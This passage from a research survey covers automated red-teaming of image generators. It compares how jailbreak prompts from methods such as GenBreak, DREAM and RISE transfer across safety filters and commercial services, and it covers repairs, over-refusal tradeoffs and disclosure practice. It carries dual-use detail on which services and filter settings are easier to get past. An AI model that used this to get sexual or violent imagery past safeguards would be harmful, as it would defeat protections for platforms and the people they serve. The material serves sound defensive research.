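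| Search ran on | Plain | Weak | Medium | Strong | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 93.8% | 84.6% | 72.1% | 54.7% |
| Weak | 91.1% | – | 78.3% | 65.5% | 50.2% |
| Medium | 97.3% | 95.2% | – | 74.9% | 55.8% |
| Strong | 99.4% | 99.3% | 97.9% | – | 55.6% |
| Maximum | 86.7% | 84.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% | – |

Prompts lose more of their effect as the safeguard gets stronger. Some of the loss is probably due to chance, since 8.9% of the prompts from the weak setting failed even on plain Stable Diffusion, the easiest target.

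Only 62.7% of the prompts found on the maximum setting (bottom row) worked on the strong setting. This breaks the pattern, since those prompts should do well on every other setting. The search on the maximum setting had few successes, so a larger share of them may have come from unreliable prompts that succeeded by luck.

The first row suggests that searching the unprotected model and reusing the successful prompts works better than searching the maximum setting directly. With the seed set used here, 93.2% of FLIRT's prompts succeeded on plain Stable Diffusion. If the transferred prompts came from that run, about 932 of 1,000 were tried on the maximum setting, and about 510 worked there. Searching the maximum setting directly gave only 362 successes in 1,000 prompts. However, these successes may include many copies of the same prompt, because the scoring rule tends to produce repeats.

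All five systems also share one generator and differ only in how strongly the program steers it away from unwanted concepts, so this is about the easiest test of whether prompts transfer.

### Three commercial services

GenBreak's test was harder because the services ran their own generators and undisclosed filters. Wang and colleagues took 100 nudity prompts from each of three methods and tried each prompt once on each service. The table shows the share of prompts that passed the filters and produced an image with a harm score above 0.5.

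| Service | GenBreak | *ART* | Curiosity-driven red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo.ai | 70% | 6% | 0% |
| fal.ai | 30% | 3% | 22% |
| Stability AI | 47% | 0% | 0% |

With 100 prompts, sampling error alone gives the 70% a range of about 60% to 78% and the 30% a range of about 22% to 40%. GenBreak's lead on Leonardo.ai and Stability AI is far too large to be due to chance, but its lead over curiosity-driven red teaming on fal.ai could be due to chance.

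How strict each service appears relative to the others depends on the attack method. GenBreak did worst on fal.ai, the only service where the curiosity-driven prompts worked at all. Those prompts mostly rely on explicit words, so fal.ai may have had a weak prompt filter and a generator that responds less to indirect wording.

According to the paper's supplement, Wang and colleagues drew the 100 prompts at random from all those used in the tests on open models, including the failures, so these figures aren't strictly transfer rates. If the sample came from the tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where 60.8% of GenBreak's nudity prompts had succeeded, the prompts did slightly better on Leonardo.ai than on the system they were trained for. In that case, Leonardo.ai was probably no stricter than Stable Diffusion with two text classifiers and its own image filter.

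Wang and colleagues attribute part of the result to reliability. On the open models, almost every image from a GenBreak prompt was harmful, while *ART*'s prompts often needed several tries. This difference matters a lot when each prompt gets only one attempt. With ten attempts each, *ART* might have narrowed the gap.

The detectors that supplied GenBreak's reward also scored these images, so the rates may include false alarms that the writer had learned to trigger. The supplement partly addresses this problem with nudity tests on Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, scored by xAI's Grok 4 Fast, which had no part in the training. Wang and colleagues report that GenBreak did best across harm thresholds, especially above 0.5.

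But an image can score above 0.5 without showing any nudity, because the scale they gave Grok assigns 0.4 to 0.6 to images with "noticeable sexual suggestiveness but no exposure." Kharlapenko's team, however, counted only explicit images. Outperforming other methods also doesn't show that the success rate was high. Wang and colleagues warn that searching over prompts alone may not be enough against the advanced image filters of commercial systems.

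### Stricter filters

Kharlapenko and colleagues ran the cleanest transfer experiment, changing only the threshold of the moderation filter. The prompt writers trained at a threshold of 0.85, which lets most images through, and had no successes at 0.05, which blocks almost anything suggestive. The FGPI-style writer had succeeded on 8.3% of images, and its strict test seems to have covered 375 images, five for each of 75 prompts. If those images were independent, the lack of successes puts the true rate below about 0.8%, at least 90% lower than before.

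The training probably explains much of this. At the loose setting, an image with a filter score of 0.6 gets through and earns a full reward, so training doesn't push the writer toward images that score lower. At the strict setting, the filter blocks everything the writer has learned to make. The writer's skill was specific to one threshold, even though the generator, filter and judge were the same.

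Li and colleagues offer DREAM's prompt collection as a test set for image services. Kharlapenko and colleagues took 1,024 prompts from DREAM's run against Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a text filter and 1,024 from its run with an image filter, and tested them on DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-2. In DREAM's own tests, 62.3% and 64.7% of the prompts had succeeded against the original two systems. On DALL-E 3, 0.8% succeeded, according to Gemini, and none succeeded on GPT-Image-2.

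The drop reflects several changes. DALL-E 3 has a different generator and different filters, Gemini's criterion is stricter than the classifier DREAM used, and DREAM generated three images per prompt. Running the same 2,048 prompts on Stable Diffusion with the Gemini judge would show how much of the drop comes from the judge, but the paper reports no such run. The judge probably doesn't account for most of a fall from over 60% to under 1%.

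A developer could mistake these low rates for evidence that a system is safe. RISE, which searched the services directly, got human-confirmed violations from 13.3% of its second-phase prompts on DALL-E 3 and 3.3% on GPT-Image-2. A developer who had used only DREAM's collection would have found almost no violations on either. A high success rate with prompts developed on another system is good evidence of a weakness, but a low rate mostly reflects that the prompts were developed elsewhere.

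JANUS, a 2026 method that optimizes a whole pool of prompts, gave a similar result. The team's own version worked on an open model and at the loose threshold. It failed at the strict threshold and on DALL-E 3 with all three sets of seed prompts. Each set had only 40 prompts, and the original seeds weren't available, so this is weaker evidence than the DREAM test.

### Reconciling GenBreak and RISE

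GenBreak's 70% and DREAM's 0.8% come from very different services, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Leonardo.ai is the only system for which both teams reported figures. When Kharlapenko and colleagues ran RISE's evolution phase on it, 46.1% of prompts succeeded according to Gemini and 40.1% according to people. The same phase reached 5.2% on DALL-E 3, 5.7% on Nano Banana 2 and 1.5% on GPT-Image-2, all confirmed by people. Judged by people, prompts succeeded seven to 26 times as often on Leonardo.ai as on the other systems. A method could therefore succeed often on Leonardo.ai and still find almost nothing on GPT-Image-2.

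RISE's 40.1% is the share of prompts that produced at least one explicit image in three. With one image per prompt, as in GenBreak's test, the rate would be between 13% and 40%, depending on how consistently the prompts worked. That is still below GenBreak's 70%. GenBreak may be the better method on permissive services, its detectors may label images explicit that people would not, or Leonardo.ai may have changed between the tests. Kharlapenko and colleagues didn't test GenBreak, so we can't tell from these two papers what explains the difference.

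The studies agree that prompts and prompt writers usually work on systems about as strict as the one where the search ran, or looser, but lose most of their effect on much stricter ones. FLIRT's matrix mostly follows this pattern, and the threshold test follows it exactly. GenBreak was trained against several filters at once, which probably helped it on services with moderate protection. Its result on Nano Banana Pro is the main evidence that it could also work against stronger protection, but that result needs to be scored on a stricter scale.

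A joint test could settle this. One team would take the same number of prompts from GenBreak, DREAM and RISE, plus a control set that no search had produced or altered, and send them all unchanged to a permissive service and several strict ones in the same week. Each service would generate three images per prompt. Reviewers who don't know which method or service an image came from would check every image the judge flags against one written definition. The team would also rerun each set on the system where its search took place. It would record each service's settings, because OpenAI lets users of its GPT-Image models choose between a default filter and a much more permissive one.

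The sample would have to be larger than GenBreak's. If 0.8% of prompts succeed on a strict service, a test with 100 prompts has a 45% chance of finding no successes. About 375 prompts would give a 95% chance of at least one. Testing 400 prompts from each of the four sources on four services, with three images per prompt on each service, requires 19,200 images. At six seconds each, generating them one at a time takes 32 hours.

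Getting the prompts would be harder than paying for the images. Wang and colleagues give GenBreak's prompts to people who provide contact details and justify their use, and DREAM's collection is available for academic safety research under access restrictions. Kharlapenko and colleagues keep RISE's prompts and strategies private, so anyone testing them would need the team to take part or would have to repeat the search.

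RISE's strategies may carry over better than finished prompts do. The team found that it could start a search on one target with strategies from another. A tester could therefore do most of the searching on a downloadable model and use a limited number of paid calls to adapt the results.

### Results that expire

Researchers can no longer run that joint test on DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's API. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company announced the retirement of DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 on November 14, 2025, and removed both from the API on May 12, 2026. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI would also remove DALL-E from ChatGPT on August 30.

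This affects a large part of the literature. DALL-E 3 was the closest the field had to a common test on a protected commercial product, and Kharlapenko and colleagues list 14 methods with reported success on it. Those papers used different versions of the system, numbers of attempts, denominators, kinds of harm and judges. Until May, a skeptical reader could have rerun two methods side by side. Now the dispute over FGPI's 85.71% and RPG-RT's 31.33% will probably remain unresolved. The RISE team gave strong reasons for doubt but did not directly refute either figure.

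Other parts of the published tests are also becoming unavailable. The table combines the shutdown dates OpenAI lists with the changes Google has announced for its own models.

| Model | Role in the published tests | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | Target for FGPI, RPG-RT and RISE | Left OpenAI's API on May 12, 2026 |
| GPT-Image-2 | RISE's strictest target | Shuts down on February 10, 2027 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Target for RISE | Deprecated on October 6, 2026, with no shutdown date |
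| GPT-4.1 | Prompt writer for two of RISE's searches on DALL-E 3 | Shuts down on January 14, 2027 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | RISE's calibrated judge | Open only to past users since September 18, 2026 |

The dated version of GPT-Image-2 is from April 21, 2026, so it will have lasted less than ten months. OpenAI promises at least three months' notice before it retires an image model, which is less time than many research projects take.

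A judge can change without the tester noticing. On October 8, Google began automatically sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A program that used the older model as its judge would then return scores from a model that nobody had calibrated for the task. A rise or fall in the success rate might come from the new judge rather than the image generator. Rescoring a small set of human-labeled images before each run would reveal a change of judge.

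The models used to write prompts can also change over time. PGJ relied on GPT-4 to rewrite forbidden requests, but when Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to repeat it, GPT-4 refused and they had to use their own model instead. They also found that providers often patch their systems against human-written prompts that used to work. So when a prompt that worked last year fails today, the cause may be a new filter, a new generator or a block on that wording, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

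Anyone can still download and run Stable Diffusion 1.4, so FLIRT's old results are easier to check than last spring's results on DALL-E 3. If every study included a downloadable generator, later researchers could rerun it for comparison. The filter around it would have to be downloadable too, because a hosted filter can be withdrawn. The RISE team's local test system uses OpenAI's moderation service, and OpenAI shut down an earlier generation of its moderation models in October 2025.

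A tester of a commercial system can record the exact model identifier, filter setting and date, and save every image where the law allows. Once the model is gone, researchers can't regenerate the images, but they can score the saved ones again with a better judge. Testers need to rerun the prompts on each new version of the product and keep the original success rate alongside the new one.

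## Using the discovered prompts to make the system safer

Once people have confirmed that the discovered prompts cause failures, a developer can use them to retrain the filters or the generator, and can rerun them on each new version of the product. Every repair has a drawback, usually that the system refuses more harmless requests or produces worse pictures. A repair can also stop every known prompt from working without making new failures any harder to find.

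### Retraining the filters

To improve a prompt filter, the developer adds the discovered prompts to its training data as examples to block, along with harmless prompts on similar subjects. This needs only text from the search, and it works well when the wording reveals the problem. It works poorly for benign-looking prompts, because harmless requests use the same words. A filter that learns to block "commuters crossing a bridge in steady drizzle" may well start refusing harmless requests for rainy scenes.

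An image filter can deal with such prompts because the harm is visible in the picture. To retrain it, the developer needs the pictures that got past the old filter, with human labels, so the search has to save images as well as prompts. Once reviewers have identified the judge's false alarms, those pictures can also help the filter learn to tell harmless pictures that look unsafe from harmful ones. If the search converged on one kind of scene, though, the filter will mostly learn to recognize that scene.

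A stricter image filter also blocks more harmless pictures. When Li and colleagues used the classifier MHSC as the filter, the stricter of two thresholds cut DREAM's success rate by more than half but blocked about 5% of harmless pictures instead of 1%. On a service that makes 4 billion pictures a week, mostly harmless, that would mean withholding about 200 million harmless pictures instead of 40 million. Errors also add up across filters. If a prompt filter and an image filter each stop 5% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, together they stop almost 10%.

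Neither GenBreak nor DREAM includes a test of retraining a filter on the discovered prompts and then searching again. Most published before-and-after tests concern the generator.

### Tuning the generator on pairs of pictures

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, adapted direct preference optimization, the method RPG-RT uses to train its prompt writer, to make generators safer. A language model writes an unsafe prompt and then a safe version that changes as little as possible, and the generator draws both. Training teaches the generator to prefer the safe picture even when it receives the unsafe prompt. The loss for one pair is

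loss = −log σ( β × [ (D(unsafe) − D_ref(unsafe)) − (D(safe) − D_ref(safe)) ] )

D is the generator's error when it removes noise from a picture, and D_ref is the same error for a frozen copy of the original generator. A low error means the generator is likely to draw that picture. The loss therefore falls as the generator gets better than the frozen copy at drawing the safe picture and worse than it at drawing the unsafe one. The team applies the same preference to the safe prompt, so the generator still draws the safe picture when someone asks for it.

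The method needs a lot of data. The team made 23,690 pairs, covering 723 concepts in seven categories of harm, and used 15,690 of them for training. A language model wrote these prompts without any search. A feedback loop could supply the unsafe prompts instead, but a benign-looking prompt has no unsafe words to remove to make a safe version. The pair could instead be two pictures from the same prompt. In the umbrella search, for example, one of the four pictures from the drizzle prompt scored low enough to serve as the safe one.

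The team trained a small add-on to the generator for each of the seven categories, then merged the add-ons. The table shows the share of pictures that Q16 or NudeNet flagged before and after tuning. People wrote the I2P and Unsafe Diffusion prompts, and the team did not train on either set. The last column gives the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, on 3,000 ordinary captions.

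| Generator | Test prompts like the training set | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 51% → 7% | 36% → 11% | 52% → 16% | 33.52 → 32.32 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51% → 12% | 35% → 12% | 55% → 17% | 34.99 → 34.13 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 49% → 9% | 31% → 8% | 47% → 11% | 35.60 → 34.67 |

These are large improvements, and the results on human-written prompts show that they extend beyond the training set. The same detectors flagged 6% of pictures made from ordinary captions, so much of the remaining 7% may be false alarms.

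The effect was less specific than the design suggests. The add-on trained only on hate reduced flagged pictures for sexual prompts to 11%, while the one trained on sexual prompts reduced them only to 16%. Tuning may push the generator toward milder pictures in general. If so, it could also degrade harmless pictures on sensitive subjects, such as medical illustrations, and testing with everyday captions would not reveal this.

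When the team used a plain black image as the preferred picture instead of the safe one, as a kind of refusal, the detectors still flagged 21% of pictures and image quality was clearly worse. Results for smaller training sets were erratic. The detectors flagged 10% of pictures when the generator was trained on a tenth of the data and 17% when it was trained on half, so differences of a few points in these experiments mean little.

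Liu, Chen and colleagues also tested prompts from four attack methods, including P4D and SneakyPrompt. Tuning cut the flagged share from 43–67% on the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 7–12%. They don't make clear whether the attacks searched for prompts using the tuned model or only the original. If they used only the original, the result shows that old attack prompts stopped working, which is much easier to achieve than resisting new ones.

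### Why old prompts are a weak test

A developer can also keep the discovered prompts as a regression test, automatically rerunning them on every version to catch old faults that return. This requires the exact prompts and settings, plus an estimate of how often each prompt fails. If a prompt used to produce an unsafe image 10% of the time, the tester needs to generate 29 images and find them all safe to be 95% confident that the rate has dropped.

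The test prompts have to stay out of the training data, because a model tuned on them may pass the test without improving on other prompts. If many of the discovered prompts are near-copies of each other, the developer should hold back whole groups of similar prompts for testing instead of a random sample.

A model can pass a regression test on known prompts and still fail on new ones. In Li and colleagues' tests, human-written prompts from Adversarial Nibbler produced sexual pictures 28.3% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.7% on RECE, a version altered to remove sexual content. But when DREAM searched for prompts against each model separately, more than 90% of the prompts it found for each one succeeded.

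To see how this can happen, using invented numbers, suppose the prompt writer in the umbrella search can write 100,000 different prompts, all equally likely, and 50,000 of them always produce an umbrella. Of those, 40,000 mention rain, 8,000 describe café terraces in the sun, and 2,000 describe sunny beaches. The search finds 400 working prompts, all about rain, and the developer considers three repairs.

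| Repair | Old finds that still work | New prompts that work | Harmless rain requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Block the 400 prompts | 0% | 49.6% | Almost none |
| Block every prompt that mentions rain | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Tune the generator to draw rain without umbrellas | 0% | 10% | 0% |

All three repairs get a perfect score on the regression test. Only a fresh search shows that the first did almost nothing, and only a test with harmless requests shows the drawback of the second.

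The success rate would soon climb back above 10% as the feedback loop moved on to terraces. The developer should therefore also compare how many target calls each search needs to find its first ten failures, and the kinds of failure it finds. Both searches should use the same budget and judge, with several restarts. Without any repair, RISE's success rate varied by almost two percentage points between batches, so a drop of that size could be chance.

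### Alternating the search and the repair

Li and colleagues used AlignGuard's method to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the prompts DREAM had found. They then trained DREAM's prompt writer for 50 more steps to adapt it to the repaired model, and tested the repair with both old and new prompts. In a second version, they alternated 50 steps of search with 50 steps of tuning for about six rounds, so that the prompt writer was updated before each repair.

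| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DREAM's success rate | After 50 more steps of search | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned once on DREAM's finds | 12.1% | 21.8% | 31.17 |
| Search and tuning alternated | 5.3% | 8.7% | 30.03 |

Before any tuning, DREAM succeeded on 92.2% of its prompts for sexual content and 87.0% for violence, and the CLIP score was 30.98. Tuning once therefore made the system safer, though a short new search nearly doubled the remaining success rate. Alternating between tuning and search cut the success rate under renewed search by more than half and lowered the CLIP score by about one point. A full search takes around 300 steps, so a longer attack might succeed more often.

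The team also tuned separate copies of the model on prompts found by other search methods, then tested each copy with every method's prompts. Attacks succeeded least often against the copy tuned on DREAM's prompts, even when they came from sets it had not been trained on. The other copies were much less effective at resisting unfamiliar prompts, which is a good reason to check how varied the prompts are before tuning a model on them.

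*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduces AdvUnlearn, which trains a model to resist attacks while removing a concept from it. At each step, the method looks for a change to the prompt that brings the concept back, then adjusts the model to resist that change. It uses the model's weights to do this search itself, so the developer doesn't need prompts from a separate search. Image quality dropped noticeably, so the team added a second goal of preserving normal results on a set of harmless prompts. They also found that adjusting the text encoder worked better than adjusting the part that removes noise, and that other diffusion models can reuse the hardened encoder.

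AdvUnlearn did not remove concepts completely, since ICER and RPG-RT both got past it. *AEGIS* (2026) reports that AdvUnlearn also fails against UnlearnDiffAtk, because traces of the concept remain in the model. Larger changes to the weights can remove more of those traces, but they also damage concepts that the model should keep.

### Counting the harmless requests that suffer

In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. They used a language model to write 1,785 harmful prompts and 4,600 harmless ones on sensitive subjects, such as a Minecraft tutorial about blowing up buildings with fireworks. The researchers tested five systems on the harmful prompts and 1,800 of the harmless ones. They counted a harmful prompt as handled safely if the system refused it or drew a harmless picture.

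| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with an image filter | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL-E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro at its strictest setting | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

Safer systems usually refused more harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.898. But DALL-E 3 through the API refused about half as many harmless prompts as FLUX1.1 Pro and still handled more harmful ones safely, so some safeguards are better than others. Comparing DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT with the API version probably gives the best idea of how much stricter filtering increases refusals of harmless prompts, because Cheng and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT used the same filters with stricter policies.

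These refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because the team kept only prompts that an open model, Chameleon, often refused. That makes the set useful for comparing a system before and after a repair. A developer can also write harmless prompts related to the repaired fault, such as rainy streets without umbrellas. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 5% to 8% requires about 1,000 separate prompts for each version.

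Rewriting harmless prompts before they reach the filter helped only partly. For prompts about illegal activities, it cut refusals by DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. FLUX1.1 Pro still refused 46% of prompts after rewriting.

Refusals can also make a generator look safer than it is. *UniSAFE* (2026) found that GPT-5 produced harmful output less often than Gemini 2.5 on every task, mostly because of refusals. Tests before and after a repair should therefore count safe pictures, refusals and unsafe pictures separately. If a repair turns unsafe pictures into refusals, the generator itself may be no safer, and the unsafe pictures could return if someone gets past the filter.

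### What developers report

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) gives figures for both sides of this tradeoff in GPT-4o's image generation. Outside testers wrote adversarial conversations by hand, and OpenAI turned thousands of them into an automated test. With only the system's blocking layers active, 4.5% of the results were unsafe and 5.9% were wrong refusals. When the chat model could also refuse, unsafe results fell to 2.9%, but wrong refusals rose to 14.4%. If both rates cover the same conversations, the extra layer caused about five wrong refusals for every unsafe result it prevented. The ratio would be different for ordinary users, who seldom write adversarial prompts.

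The automated test OpenAI reported for ChatGPT Images 2.5 used prompts meant to elicit forbidden pictures, so it can't show how often harmless requests fail. OpenAI says it now judges the harm in actual results instead of checking them against a list of categories, and has expanded its monitoring of the product in use. It also runs several sets of evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors.

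Google gives less detail about Nano Banana 2. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, mentions automated and human evaluations and says that red teaming helped improve the model. Google DeepMind adds on its product page that the tests covered content safety, child safety and representation. These statements are too general for a reader to judge how hard the tests were or whether the fixes worked.

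### Handling and publishing the finds

People have to look at the pictures to confirm that the discovered prompts work, and each person may see hundreds. In DREAM's user study, 30 adult volunteers each rated five prompts for each of 24 combinations of harm, model and method. With three pictures per prompt, that apparently comes to 360 pictures per person. The volunteers received content warnings, could leave at any time, and had access to mental health support. For later tests, Li and colleagues had a few coauthors label the pictures, and the RISE team also labeled its own. Small teams expose fewer people, but each person sees more, so testers should have software remove the obviously harmless pictures first and take turns reviewing the rest.

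Storage needs similar care. For a downloadable generator, the tester can delete a picture after labeling it and keep only the prompt, random seed and settings. For a commercial service, the tester usually has to save the picture itself, with restricted access and a deletion date. Some pictures are illegal to keep. The prompts also need protection.

Outside researchers usually report failures to the provider before they publish. Li and colleagues gave the affected developers 60 days to address the problems, and Kharlapenko and colleagues also coordinate with providers. A useful report describes the kind of failure and how often it occurs, with several examples. If the provider receives only a list of prompts, it may block just those prompts, as in the first repair in the umbrella example. The researchers can rerun a short search after the fix to check whether it blocks more than the reported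 prompts.

Teams differ in what they make public. Kharlapenko and colleagues plan to release RISE's code, their local test system, and the judge's criteria for nudity, graphic violence and self-injury. They withhold the criteria for hate and suicide, the strategies, the final prompts and the unsafe pictures. Ma and colleagues released ADVPIE's code and printed several prompts in their paper, naming the system each one worked on.

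Withholding prompts protects people only temporarily if the code is public. RISE uses 4,000 target calls, which take less than seven hours at six seconds a picture, so a capable attacker could repeat the search on a system that the provider has not repaired. Withholding prompts also keeps others from checking the success rates directly. Once the provider has had time to make repairs, giving other researchers controlled access to prompts that still work, as the DREAM team offers to do, seems the best compromise. Harmless test sets such as OVERT carry much less risk, and researchers can publish them in full.
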